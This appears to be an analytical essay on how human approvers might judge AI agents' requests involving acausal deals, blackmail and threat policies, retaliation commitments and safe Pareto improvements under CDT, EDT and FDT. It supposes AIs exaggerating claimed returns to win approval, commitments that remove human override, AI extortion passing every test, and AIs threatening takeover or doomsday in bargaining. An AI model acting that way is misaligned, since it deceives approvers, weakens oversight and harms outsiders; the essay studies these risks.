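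Oesterheld also gives a simplified calculation. Suppose *n* parties always make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit *b* for its own values, or a benefit *c* for each of *k* parties picked at random. If they all help others, each can expect help from n × k/n = k parties, so helping is better whenever:

k × c > b

With *k* = 1, a party should help a stranger's values whenever it can do slightly more for those values than for its own. Oesterheld admits that the perfect symmetry is unrealistic, but an AI that accepted the argument would ask its approver to divert resources from her company to strangers whenever the strangers' values stood to gain slightly more.

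The party who receives help need not be able to return it. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* describes a case in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. It tentatively concludes that Alice should help Charlie. If she helps the person whose choice is evidence about hers, Bob probably does the same by helping Alice, whose choice is evidence about his. In an ordinary deal, an approver would check whether the recipient was likely to return the help, but according to EDT this deal can be good even if Charlie never does anything for Alice.

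The other party doesn't need to think about the deal. A comment on the same FAQ points out that ECL could in principle work with a rock, if one's action were evidence about whether the rock would fall. Trade by prediction wouldn't work with a rock, because a rock can't make predictions.

Investigating the other side can remove the reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player is about to post her answer when a postal worker, who has become almost perfect at predicting these games, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. She can now learn almost nothing new about their choices from her own, so EDT favours defecting. It would also favour defecting if he had said that everyone else would cooperate. A player who used an updateless theory, or who had bound herself before the conversation, would still cooperate. If an approver asks for a thorough report on the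 other side, EDT could therefore oppose a deal that it favoured before she asked.

### One deal under both standards

No published work seems to test an acausal deal against either approval standard, so the following example is invented, and its results follow from the definitions of the three theories. An AI asks permission to give something to a distant party, which would leave the approver worse off by 1. The distant party may give her something worth 10 to her, with a probability of 0.6 if she approves and 0.3 if she refuses. These probabilities are assumed, although they would be hard to know in practice.

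EDT uses both probabilities, so giving is worth:

(0.6 × 10 − 1) − 0.3 × 10 = +2

For CDT, the gift has some probability *p* that her choice can't change, so giving is worth:

(p × 10 − 1) − p × 10 = −1

If half of the difference between 0.6 and 0.3 comes from a shared decision procedure, FDT values giving at:

0.5 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 = +0.5

Suppose the approver has 60% credence in CDT and 20% in each of the others. The weighted sum is:

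0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1

She should refuse, but only just. The table shows what happens if the other side's gift is larger and nothing else changes.

| Value of the gift | CDT | EDT | FDT | Weighted sum | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | −0.1 (refuse) | Refuse |
| 12 | −1 | +2.6 | +0.8 | +0.08 (approve) | Refuse |
| 1,000 | −1 | +299 | +149 | +89 (approve) | Refuse |

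The weighted sum is positive if the gift is worth more than about 11.1. The agreement rule rejects the deal however large the gift is, unless the approver uses a version that tolerates a loss of 1.

The result also depends on where the correlation comes from. If it exists entirely because the other side predicts the approver's decision procedure, all of it counts under FDT, and giving is worth +2, as it is under EDT. With a gift of 10, the weighted sum then rises from −0.1 to +0.2, and she should approve. If the correlation comes from shared habits unrelated to how either side decides, giving is worth −1 under FDT and the sum falls to −0.4. The probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 in every version, so a memo must also include the source of the correlation, as with the dataset contract.

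### The veto

As long as CDT is on her list, an approver must therefore reject every acausal deal that involves any loss, however little credence she gives CDT. Even if she were 99% sure of EDT, she would have to refuse a gift worth 1,000 to avoid losing 1.

The veto does not block some deals that look acausal. If the approver cares about the other side, giving can be worthwhile for the good it causes. Suppose she gives up 1 unit and they gain 10. CDT favours giving if she values each unit of their gain at more than a tenth of a unit of her own.

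CDT can also favour a commitment made early enough, such as one made before the forecast in Newcomb's problem. In Oesterheld's version, a perfectly reliable being will copy a person atom by atom tonight and make her play the donation game against 19 copies tomorrow. If she binds herself today to cooperate, she causes the copies to cooperate too. So CDT could justify approving an AI's request to adopt a cooperative policy before its developer copies it. This reasoning doesn't extend to a distant civilisation that already exists. Oesterheld gives the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics as a partial exception, because it implies that near-copies of a person keep appearing in new branches after she commits.

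The first argument against the veto is that everyone does worse if everyone uses it. Twenty approvers who played the donation game with CDT on their lists would each get $5 instead of $38, and each could see this in advance. CDT itself would sometimes recommend against adopting the veto. Suppose a head office is writing one approval rule for 20 branches that will later play the donation game against each other. A rule without the veto would cause all of them to cooperate, leaving each branch $33 better off. Once the branches make their own decisions, CDT recommends that each one defect.

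Supporters of ECL also think the gains could be large. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to the idea, argues that its main practical implication may be to build advanced AI that cooperates with other value systems. In a conversation reported in the FAQ, Oesterheld estimated that acting on ECL was worth about as much to his values as a 1.5-to-5-fold increase in the resources held by him and by agents who share his values and whose choices correlate strongly with his. This is a rough personal estimate, but an approver who gave it even modest weight would conclude that a complete ban gives up a lot of expected value.

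On the other side, the loss from an acausal deal is certain, but nobody can ever observe the return. Even a player who wins money by cooperating with her exact copy has proved nothing, as Oesterheld concedes, because followers of CDT can answer her as they answer one-boxers. A supplier who fails to deliver soon loses customers, but an AI could propose acausal deals for years without the approver learning whether any of them had worked. It could also exaggerate the gift, which would raise the weighted sum but not affect the veto. In the example, raising the claim from 10 to 12 was enough to get approval under the weighted sum.

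The reasoning behind a deal could also be wrong. Oesterheld warns that if cooperation of this kind doesn't work at all, building an AI to care directly about the values of distant civilisations would be much worse than giving it our own. He sees advantages in letting an AI work out the compromise itself, since it might correct its designers' mistakes, or stop compromising if it found that nobody else existed. A commenter on the FAQ goes further and would like AIs to become philosophically competent and solve decision theory before making such decisions.

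An approver may also lose less by using the veto than its critics fear. Critch believes that acausal reasoning mostly pushes people a little further towards values they already hold, such as honesty, non-violence and cooperation. If he is right, an approver could accept much of the same conduct for ordinary reasons. His reviewer is less sure, because the norms of distant civilisations might depend on circumstances nobody here knows about.

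For small gifts, a spending limit would give an approver most of the veto's protection. If she allowed acausal gifts up to a total cost of 100 a year, she could lose at most 100 a year according to CDT, however large a return the AI claimed. She would still want a good reason to spend the money, but a ban would protect her from little beyond losing it. The case for a veto is much better when the potential loss has no upper limit, as with building a successor that serves strangers' values forever. If the theory behind such a commitment is wrong, nobody will discover the error or be able to undo the commitment.

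### When followers of EDT disagree

An approver who puts a single figure for EDT in the weighted sum assumes that everyone who accepts EDT would calculate the same figure. DiGiovanni points out that they may disagree even about what it means to decide to cooperate. It could mean committing to cooperate with everyone who makes the same commitment, or doing something cooperative in a particular situation.

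The FAQ relies on the first meaning. Civilisations' options differ so much that hardly any concrete act in one has an obvious counterpart in another. Oesterheld's example, *Superrational cake cutting*, shows the same difficulty with only three players. They own different amounts of two kinds of cake, like them to different degrees and can't communicate. All three could gain by exchanging cake, but infinitely many exchanges would achieve this, so no player knows what to expect in return for a slice. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem in which nobody is sure of the others' values or circumstances.

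To try to avoid these difficulties, the FAQ proposes an abstract commitment to do one's best from now on for the combined values of everyone one cooperates with. If many civilisations consider this commitment from similar positions, one civilisation making it is evidence that others make it too, even if they all act differently afterwards.

A commenter on the FAQ objects that intending to help is not the same as making one's future self help. A person who isn't bound by her intention will have to choose again when helping strangers would leave her worse off. That choice will be evidence about others who choose in much the same concrete situation, and there may be few of them. The objection is weaker for an AI that can build a successor bound to keep the commitment. But a veto makes most sense for this kind of open-ended commitment, and the commenter would be wary of any irreversible change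 of values that rested on such a complicated argument.

The invented deal shows how much this could matter. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 if the relevant decision is the general commitment, but 0.35 and 0.3 if it is the particular gift, because the correlation is weaker. In the second case, giving is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 under EDT instead of +2. If half of the smaller difference comes from a shared procedure, giving is worth −0.75 under FDT, and the weighted sum falls to −0.85. All three theories would now recommend against the deal, although nobody has changed their values or their credence in EDT. The gift would have to be worth about 67 before the weighted sum favoured giving.

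DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises a further doubt about whether ECL should affect what humans and early AIs do. On the model of decision-making sketched there, agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. That would leave little to trade, because parties with the same values already want to do the same things for each other. Oesterheld was sceptical of a similar worry, since an agent can use EDT whatever it values. This shows that agents with different values *can* reason alike, but not how strongly their choices are correlated, which the approver needs to know. Work on the subject has slowed, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on ECL says the idea is not currently one of the Center's priorities.

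Followers of EDT can also disagree about whom to help. DiGiovanni notes that the answer depends heavily on anthropics, the study of what people should infer from their own existence and observations. In another invented case, an AI starts with equal credence in two theories of the universe. On the first, a million civilisations are in our position and the AI's potential partners mostly value art. On the second, nine million are in our position and there are just as many potential partners as on the first, but they mostly value knowledge.

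Some philosophers hold that our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers are in our position. On this view, the second theory is nine times as likely as the first, and the AI should be 90% confident that its partners mostly value knowledge. Others hold that our existence favours neither theory, because both imply that someone is in our position, so the odds stay even. EDT is compatible with both views. An AI with the first view might ask permission to fund research, while an AI with the second would have no reason to prefer research to art.

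## Testing policies on threats

A party that can predict an AI well enough to trade with it could also use its predictions to extort money. The AI might then ask its approver for permission to give in to a threat it has already received, to adopt a standing refusal (a binding commitment never to give in), or to commit itself to making threats or retaliating against anyone who attacks it. The second and third requests are for threat policies, which are rules fixed in advance for answering or making threats.

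### After the letter arrives

XOR Blackmail is the termite case that critics use against EDT. The homeowner gets a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she will pay or her house has termites, but not both (which is what "XOR" means in logic). Termites would cost her $1 million. Suppose the predictor behind the letter never errs, and the chance of termites was 1% before the letter came.

EDT favours paying by $999,000, the cost of the termites minus the payment, and CDT favours refusing by $1,000. FDT also favours refusing, but it compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. The policy of paying loses $1,000 only when the house is sound, so it is worse by 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average.

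Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between CDT and FDT by asking a woman who refused to pay, and who has termites, what would have happened if she had paid. If she follows CDT, she answers that the letter would still have come and she would be $1,000 poorer, which implies that a predictor who never errs would have erred. If she follows FDT, she answers that the predictor would never have sent the letter.

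Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because a follower of EDT pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper defending FDT, treats the case as fatal to EDT because the correlation between paying and having a sound house is spurious, since paying doesn't change whether the house has termites. A follower of EDT can correctly reply that the letter has arrived and that nobody who holds one and pays ever has termites, but this is true only because the predictor chooses whom to write to. As Yudkowsky points out in *termite dilemma*, the predictor can collect from every follower of EDT in town whose house he has checked is sound. People who refuse to pay hear from him only when they do have termites, so for them the letter is a free warning. Yudkowsky would not call this blackmail in the normal sense, since the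 predictor didn't put the termites there.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case that, unlike XOR Blackmail, needs no predictor, so an approver can't dismiss it on the grounds that nobody can predict her that well. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, then show him a light that is red 90% of the time if he will be tortured and 10% of the time if he won't. There are two rounds, and his captors erase his memory after each. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. He is certain that he always decides the same way. EDT favours paying, even though the payment doesn't affect the coin toss, because a red light that he may have rigged himself is weaker evidence of torture. The argument relies on a disputed view of what people should infer when they don't know which round they are in, so XOR Blackmail remains the simpler example.

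Mechanical Blackmail is closer to an ordinary threat. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She can perfectly predict whether the victim would pay, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim would.

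Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT and EDT both favour paying in this case, because the program is already running and paying $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. FDT favours refusing, because a person whose decision procedure refuses to pay never gets the message.

EDT agrees with CDT about the mechanical blackmail but not about the termite letter, because the two messages reveal different things. MacDermott and colleagues explain that EDT agrees with CDT in Transparent Newcomb because the chooser can see whether the second box is full, so her choice is no longer evidence about its contents. The mechanical blackmailer's message likewise shows the victim what the blackmailer predicted. The termite letter leaves the homeowner unsure whether she has termites, so her choice is still evidence about them.

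| After the message arrives | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse, by $1,000 | Pay, by $999,000 | Refuse, by $990 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | Pay, by $999,000 | Pay, by $999,000 | Refuse, by $1,000 |

### Neither answer passes

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss approval, but their verdicts determine how the agreement rule applies. With all three theories on the list, neither paying nor refusing passes in either case, so the outcome depends on the default. If the AI needs permission to pay, the approver must withhold it, and the AI refuses. If the AI pays such demands automatically and needs permission to stop, the approver must withhold that permission too, and the AI pays.

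Removing FDT from the list would let a policy of paying pass in Mechanical Blackmail, and a blackmailer who knew this could safely run her program. Tolerating losses of up to $1,000 would similarly let paying pass in both cases, and anyone who learned the limit could set demands just below it.

The weighted sum does worse in XOR Blackmail. Suppose the approver has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT:

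Case for paying: 0.01 × $999,000 = $9,990

Case for refusing: 0.99 × $1,000 = $990

She pays, although she is almost certain that the payment achieves nothing. In general, she will pay any demand smaller than the possible loss multiplied by her credence in EDT, so here she will pay anything under $10,000. A predictor who knew her credences could collect from her whenever her house was sound, as long as he asked for less than that.

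In Mechanical Blackmail, even 99% credence in FDT isn't enough to justify refusing, because the weighted stakes are $990 for refusing and $9,990 for paying. In the hitchhiker case, by contrast, 1% credence in FDT was enough to justify paying the driver. The stake under FDT was $979,010 in that case because the driver's forecast determined whether the traveller lived, whereas the forecast in Mechanical Blackmail determines only whether the victim loses $1,000.

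Some philosophers think paying is correct. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not perfect, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, because once the threat has been made, avoiding it "isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

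Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people facing a demand, those who follow CDT lose less. Followers of FDT do better only if the comparison includes the threats they never receive, and Schwarz accepts that this is a sensible comparison for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. An approver is in the victim's position if she has already received a demand, but in the engineer's if an AI asks her to approve a standing refusal before any demand has come.

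### Choosing before any letter

Suppose the homeowner can bind herself now, before the predictor has investigated her or her house. Her expected losses are:

Pay if the letter comes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse if the letter comes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Refusing is better by $990, and EDT now favours it. Without a letter, her choice of policy is no evidence about termites, so under EDT the policies differ only in the money she would hand over. CDT also recommends committing to refuse, because binding herself causes the predictor to foresee a refusal. FDT already favoured refusing, so its followers don't need the commitment, but it does them no harm. A standing refusal therefore passes the agreement rule. The weighted sum also favours it unless the approver is certain that she would have refused anyway, in which case the commitment makes no difference.

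The gain from refusing can be much larger for an AI. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI that trades on the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can read its code sends it the equivalent of the termite letter and asks for $100 million. A policy of paying costs, on average, 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million more than refusing.

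The theories also agree in Mechanical Blackmail if the choice is moved earlier. A follower of CDT or EDT who can commit to refusing before the blackmailer makes her prediction will never receive the threat. If she were otherwise certain to be blackmailed, she would pay up to $1,000 for the chance to commit.

The commitment has to bind the approver as well as the AI. Suppose an approver with 1% credence in EDT signs a standing refusal on Monday, and the termite letter arrives on Friday. Her weighted sum now favours paying, so she will want to release the AI from its policy. If she can, the predictor only has to predict her decision, and the policy gives no protection. A human override is usually a safeguard, but here it would defeat the purpose of the commitment. She could keep the power to cancel the policy, but only for threats that have not yet arrived.

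### When the prediction came first

These agreements depend on the commitment coming before the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein show what happens otherwise with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original code and a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each. Only a payment of $100 million from the AI would deactivate the virus, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this. After he obtains the code but before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI can modify itself so that it would refuse to pay.

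He bases his prediction on the old code, which the modification doesn't alter, so CDT treats the chance of a threat as fixed. The modification is pointless if no threat is coming, and if one is, it turns a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. CDT therefore recommends against the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a follower of CDT might pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

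They would prefer the AI to reason that the old code, faced with the same choice, will reach the same conclusion, so if it modifies itself now, the researcher will have foreseen this and will hold back. FDT supports this reasoning. EDT should too, as long as no virus has appeared, because the AI's choice to modify itself is evidence about what the researcher found in the code. CDT then disagrees with EDT and FDT, so the standing refusal fails the agreement rule, which it passed when the prediction came later.

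The weighted sum depends on how likely the threat is under CDT. Suppose the AI would pay if it didn't modify itself. Under EDT and FDT, the modification saves $100 million. If the threat is certain under CDT, the modification costs $50 million under that theory, and an approver should reject it if her credence in CDT is above two thirds. If the threat's probability under CDT is 10%, the expected cost is only $5 million, and she should reject the modification only if her credence in CDT is above about 95%.

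A request for a standing refusal should therefore list everyone who might already have a copy of the AI or a detailed record of its behaviour. The approver can sometimes bring CDT back into agreement by making the commitment visible. If the researcher could inspect the modified AI before releasing his virus, the modification would cause him to hold back.

Settling the policy before anyone outside the developer has a copy would be safer still. This resembles Cohesive Decision Theory. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, people should do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning of their lives, before anyone had made predictions about them. A developer can actually choose at that point, because it decides what the AI will be like before release. But it can't foresee every kind of threat, and a policy it adds in an update comes too late for predictions based on the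 old version.

### What refusing can cost

Real threateners make mistakes, and a committed refuser then suffers the full harm. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a mechanical blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A person who would pay always gets the threat and loses $1,000, while a refuser's expected loss is 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. FDT therefore still favours refusing, even after the threat has arrived and the victim knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her.

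FDT favours paying at a higher error rate. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example, but this must be a slip, because it is lower than the rate at which they recommend refusing. The two policies break even at 0.1% by their method.

The same sum works for other threats, provided that people who would pay always receive them. A standing refusal is better if:

chance of a threat despite the refusal × harm < demand

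The researcher with the virus makes a demand two thirds as large as the harm he threatens, so refusing is worthwhile even if he threatens refusers more than half the time. For Schwarz's victim, if ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is worthwhile only if fewer than one refuser in a million receives the threat. Refusing in advance is therefore hardest to justify when a small demand is backed by an enormous harm, and an approver could reasonably exclude such demands from the policy. But threateners who learned of the exclusion would start making small demands.

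The chance that someone will make a threat despite the refusal policy is also hard to estimate. Some threateners never learn of the policy or don't believe it, and some would carry out a threat at a loss so that their next victim takes them seriously. The perfect blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail has no such motives, which makes that case the most favorable one for refusal.

Firm policies can also conflict. Suppose a factory buys parts for 4 that are worth 10 to it and cost the supplier 2 to make. The supplier's AI raises the price to 6 and commits to stopping deliveries if the factory won't pay. The factory's AI has a policy of refusing to give in to threats, and it treats the new price as a threat. Each side would still have gained 4 from every delivery at the new price, but now both get nothing. Each approver may have signed a policy that passed under every decision theory because the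 memo assumed that the other side would back down. The theories' agreement doesn't test that assumption, since they all rely on it.

The factory's approver also needed a definition of a threat, because a seller who won't sell below a certain price is usually just bargaining. A broad definition would turn ordinary negotiations into deadlocks, and a narrow one would let a threatener rephrase his demand as an offer. In a commitment race, where both sides hurry to bind themselves before the other does, neither has much time to check how the other defines a threat.

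### What a supporter of CDT might build

CDT favours paying once a threat has arrived, but many people who accept CDT don't want AI systems that pay. They regard CDT as a test of which acts are rational, and treat the choice of decision procedure for a machine as a separate question. Building an AI is itself an act with effects, and one effect of building an AI that refuses is that fewer people threaten it. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about their blackmail cases, where CDT recommends paying but also building agents that refuse.

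Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. Some causal theorists accept that CDT doesn't endorse itself. An approver can approve a standing refusal without settling that dispute. Even if she were certain of CDT, she could approve one for threats that nobody has yet planned, and would have to reject it only in cases like Retro Blackmail.

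Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. In his example, a man has a guilty secret, and the woman who knows it would also suffer if it came out. If the man is proud enough to prefer ruining them both to paying her, refusing is rational under CDT, and she has no reason to threaten him. Schwarz observes that followers of CDT "with a vengeful streak" rarely face blackmail, although he would choose to build an agent that cares what happens to others.

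Changing an AI's values is also a form of commitment, and making an AI proud carries different risks from making it caring. A proud AI might refuse a demand even when refusing would mostly harm other people. A caring AI would give threateners a new target, the people it cares about. Vengefulness is riskier than either because it gives the AI a reason to cause harm itself.

### Commitments to retaliate

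If an AI refuses a demand, the threatener decides whether to do any harm, but an AI that retaliates does the harm itself. The blackmail papers don't examine commitments to retaliate, but the definitions of the three theories are enough to work through an invented case.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival will attack a company's computers this year, which would cost the company $10 million. The company's AI asks permission to bind itself to disable the servers of any attacker. Carrying this out would cost the company another $1 million and cost outsiders who rely on those servers $4 million. The rival would learn of the policy before deciding, and the chance of an attack would fall to 2%. If the company counts outsiders' losses as its own, the expected losses are:

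Without the policy: 0.20 × $10 million = $2 million

With the policy: 0.02 × ($10 million + $1 million + $4 million) = $300,000

The policy saves $1.7 million, and because its effect on the rival is causal, all three theories recommend it. If the rival attacks anyway, disabling its servers would do another $5 million of damage and would not undo the attack. CDT and EDT would then recommend against disabling them. FDT may still recommend it if the rival's decision depended on a prediction of how the AI would respond. The approver will have committed the AI to an action that two of the three theories recommend against when the time comes to carry it out, and that hurts people who had no part in the attack.

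She can't avoid this by planning to cancel the retaliation, because a rival who expected her to cancel it would not be deterred. A bluff might work against a rival who can't inspect the AI, since the benefit comes entirely from what the rival believes. But an AI that can prove its commitments to others usually can't bluff.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of deterrence. If the policy reduced the chance of an attack only to 15%, the expected loss would be $2.25 million, more than with no policy. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the AI blames the wrong party and attacks someone innocent, who might have a retaliation policy too.

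The result also depends on whose losses count. If disabling the servers would cost outsiders $100 million, the expected loss with the policy would be $2.22 million, and the company should reject the policy. But a company that ignored outsiders would count only its own expected loss of $220,000 and approve the policy under all three theories. Decision theories take the approver's values as given, so their agreement is not evidence that a policy is acceptable to the people it would harm.

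Extortion can also pass both the agreement rule and the weighted sum. Suppose an AI asks permission to run the mechanical blackmailer's program against someone who is practically certain to pay. Running the program would cause the victim to send $1,000. If the chance of payment is above about 99.9%, the expected gain outweighs the risk of losing $1 million, and CDT, EDT and FDT can all favour running it. An approver therefore has to rule out extortion on legal or moral grounds before she applies either test.

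## Commitments that leave every party better off

An AI facing a threat has options besides paying, refusing and threatening back. In the deadlock between the factory and its supplier, the AIs could have kept their price policies but agreed beforehand on a milder fallback, such as a tenth of the usual deliveries at the old price. Researchers call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and it is "safe" if this holds whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used.

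In DiGiovanni's definition, each party has a program, meaning a rule for acting that can depend on the other parties' programs. Let p be the list of programs the parties would originally have used, and let f be a change that turns p into a new list, f(p). Then f is an SPI for a set P of such lists if:

U_i(f(p)) ≥ U_i(p) for every party i and every p in P

U_i is party i's payoff. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) also require at least one party to get a strictly higher payoff for at least one p.

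This appeals to an approver because the parties don't have to agree on a fair split, and she doesn't have to predict how they would have bargained. But the definition compares each p only with its own transformed version. It doesn't cover a party that picks a different p because it knows f will be applied, and several of the open problems with SPIs arise from this gap.

### Surrogate goals

The idea began with a narrower proposal called surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed the more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

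*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who leaves some business decisions to an AI. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI care beforehand as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses to give in and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

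Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $5,000, his AI gives in 40% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when it refuses. Without the surrogate goal, Bob's expected loss from the adverts is 0.6 × $5,000 = $3,000. With the surrogate goal, he loses nothing to the adverts if Alice makes the new threat instead, and his chance of having to leave the market is still 40%.

So far, Alice has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni's version gives her one by making the AI respond to it as if it were slightly more costly to carry out. Threatening to burn $100 might then be as persuasive as threatening to buy $101 worth of adverts.

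The discount has to be small. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the bargaining with a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If a threat has credibility k (from 0 to 1), and carrying it out would cost the target T and the threatener C, the target ends up paying:

R = k × (T − C) / 2

With k = 0.5, T = $100,000 and C = $20,000, the payment is $20,000. If the surrogate threat costs the threatener $10,000, the payment rises to $22,500. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. The target may therefore make the surrogate threat too expensive to deflect anything, or so cheap that the payment rises.

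An approver would also have to let the AI sometimes make real concessions to stop someone from burning their own money. When someone threatens to do this, the approver will want to block the concession, because the threat can't hurt her. But if Alice expects this, she will go back to threatening adverts, so a human override would defeat the commitment's purpose, as it would with a standing refusal.

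### Renegotiation

Renegotiation can achieve something similar without changing what the AI cares about. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs negotiate over what values to give a successor, and each will attempt a takeover if they fail to agree. A's program has it demand a 50% share whatever happens. B's program has it demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device.

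Each AI could put its original program inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. Check whether the other side is also using a renegotiation program. If it isn't, follow the original program.
2. If it is, make the same demand as before: 50% for A and 80% for B.
3. If the demands are incompatible, propose a fallback, here "attempt takeover, without any doomsday devices".
4. If both sides propose the same fallback, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the original programs would have done.

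The table applies the same change to three pairs of demands, two of them invented.

| A's demand | B's demand | Original outcome | Outcome with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Even split | Even split |
| 20% | 80%, with the device | 20/80 split | 20/80 split |
| 50% | 80%, with the device | Doomsday | Attempted takeovers without the device |

In the last row, the AIs still fight, but both prefer this fight to doomsday. Neither has lowered its demand, so neither has become easier to exploit.

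Parties can accept a commitment that leaves them all better off even if they disagree about what would have happened without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show this with a version of the game of chicken. If each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, no fixed compromise will satisfy both. They can instead each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote.

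| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For the second row, the players use an option that the second player would never choose alone. It gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, and the first then transfers 3 to the second. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic structure is the same. A player who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, and every other payoff is higher than before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. If they do, neither player can end up worse off, whichever outcome they expected.

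### Robust to strategies, but not to decision theories

Halving every payoff and adding 2.5 doesn't change how CDT, EDT or FDT ranks the options within the game, provided the probabilities stay the same. But an approver must decide whether to accept the new game, and the theories can disagree about how her decision relates to the other side's strategy. DiGiovanni's list of open questions to hand over to AI research assistants later includes how attitudes to decision theory affect incentives to use SPIs. The following invented case shows one way these attitudes could matter.

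Suppose a rival has already locked in its demand after reliably predicting whether the approver would accept a renegotiation clause. If it predicted that she would accept, it demanded more, because a failed negotiation would do less damage. The chance that the two sides' demands clash is 50% if it predicted that she would accept and 10% if it predicted that she would refuse. If they clash, she loses 100 without the clause and 40 with it.

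According to CDT, the chance of a clash is some number q that she can no longer change. Accepting cuts her expected loss from 100q to 40q, so she should accept. EDT uses the chances given each choice:

Accept: 0.5 × 40 = 20

Refuse: 0.1 × 100 = 10

EDT therefore favours refusing, and FDT agrees if the rival was predicting her decision procedure. The clause is still an SPI, because it leaves both sides at least as well off for any given pair of demands. But it fails the agreement rule. If she puts q at 30%, CDT favours accepting by 18 and the other two favour refusing by 10. The weighted sum then favours accepting only if her credence in CDT is above about 36%.

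If the rival could see her answer before setting its demand, all three theories would favour refusing. DiGiovanni compares this problem to moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks. Counterparts who foresee the problem will take part in an SPI only if their participation doesn't encourage higher demands, and DiGiovanni gives two candidate conditions under which it wouldn't.

*Participation independence* means that an agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the other side hadn't taken part. *Foreknowledge independence* means that its demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An AI that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

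DiGiovanni finds the case for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The invented case supports requiring it. The rival's demand is already fixed, so the demand satisfies participation independence on a causal reading, yet EDT and FDT still oppose the clause. With foreknowledge independence, the chance of a clash would be 10% whatever the approver did. She would lose 4 by accepting and 10 by refusing, so all three theories would favour accepting. An approver who isn't sure that CDT is right therefore has a reason to ask for the stricter condition.

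### Whether each party would take part

A party might agree that an SPI would help everyone and still prefer not to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain conditions each party prefers to take part. In one of their examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and neither principal gets anything. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to give way. They could avoid losing the meeting by agreeing to use the third slot whenever their choices clash.

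The principals might also disagree about the fallback, since each would prefer their own favourite slot there too. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem, called the SPI selection problem, by having each side announce a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other side's program, and choosing from the overlap. They show that each side does at least as well by including fallbacks that guarantee everyone the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient agreement, meaning one where neither side can do better without hurting the other.

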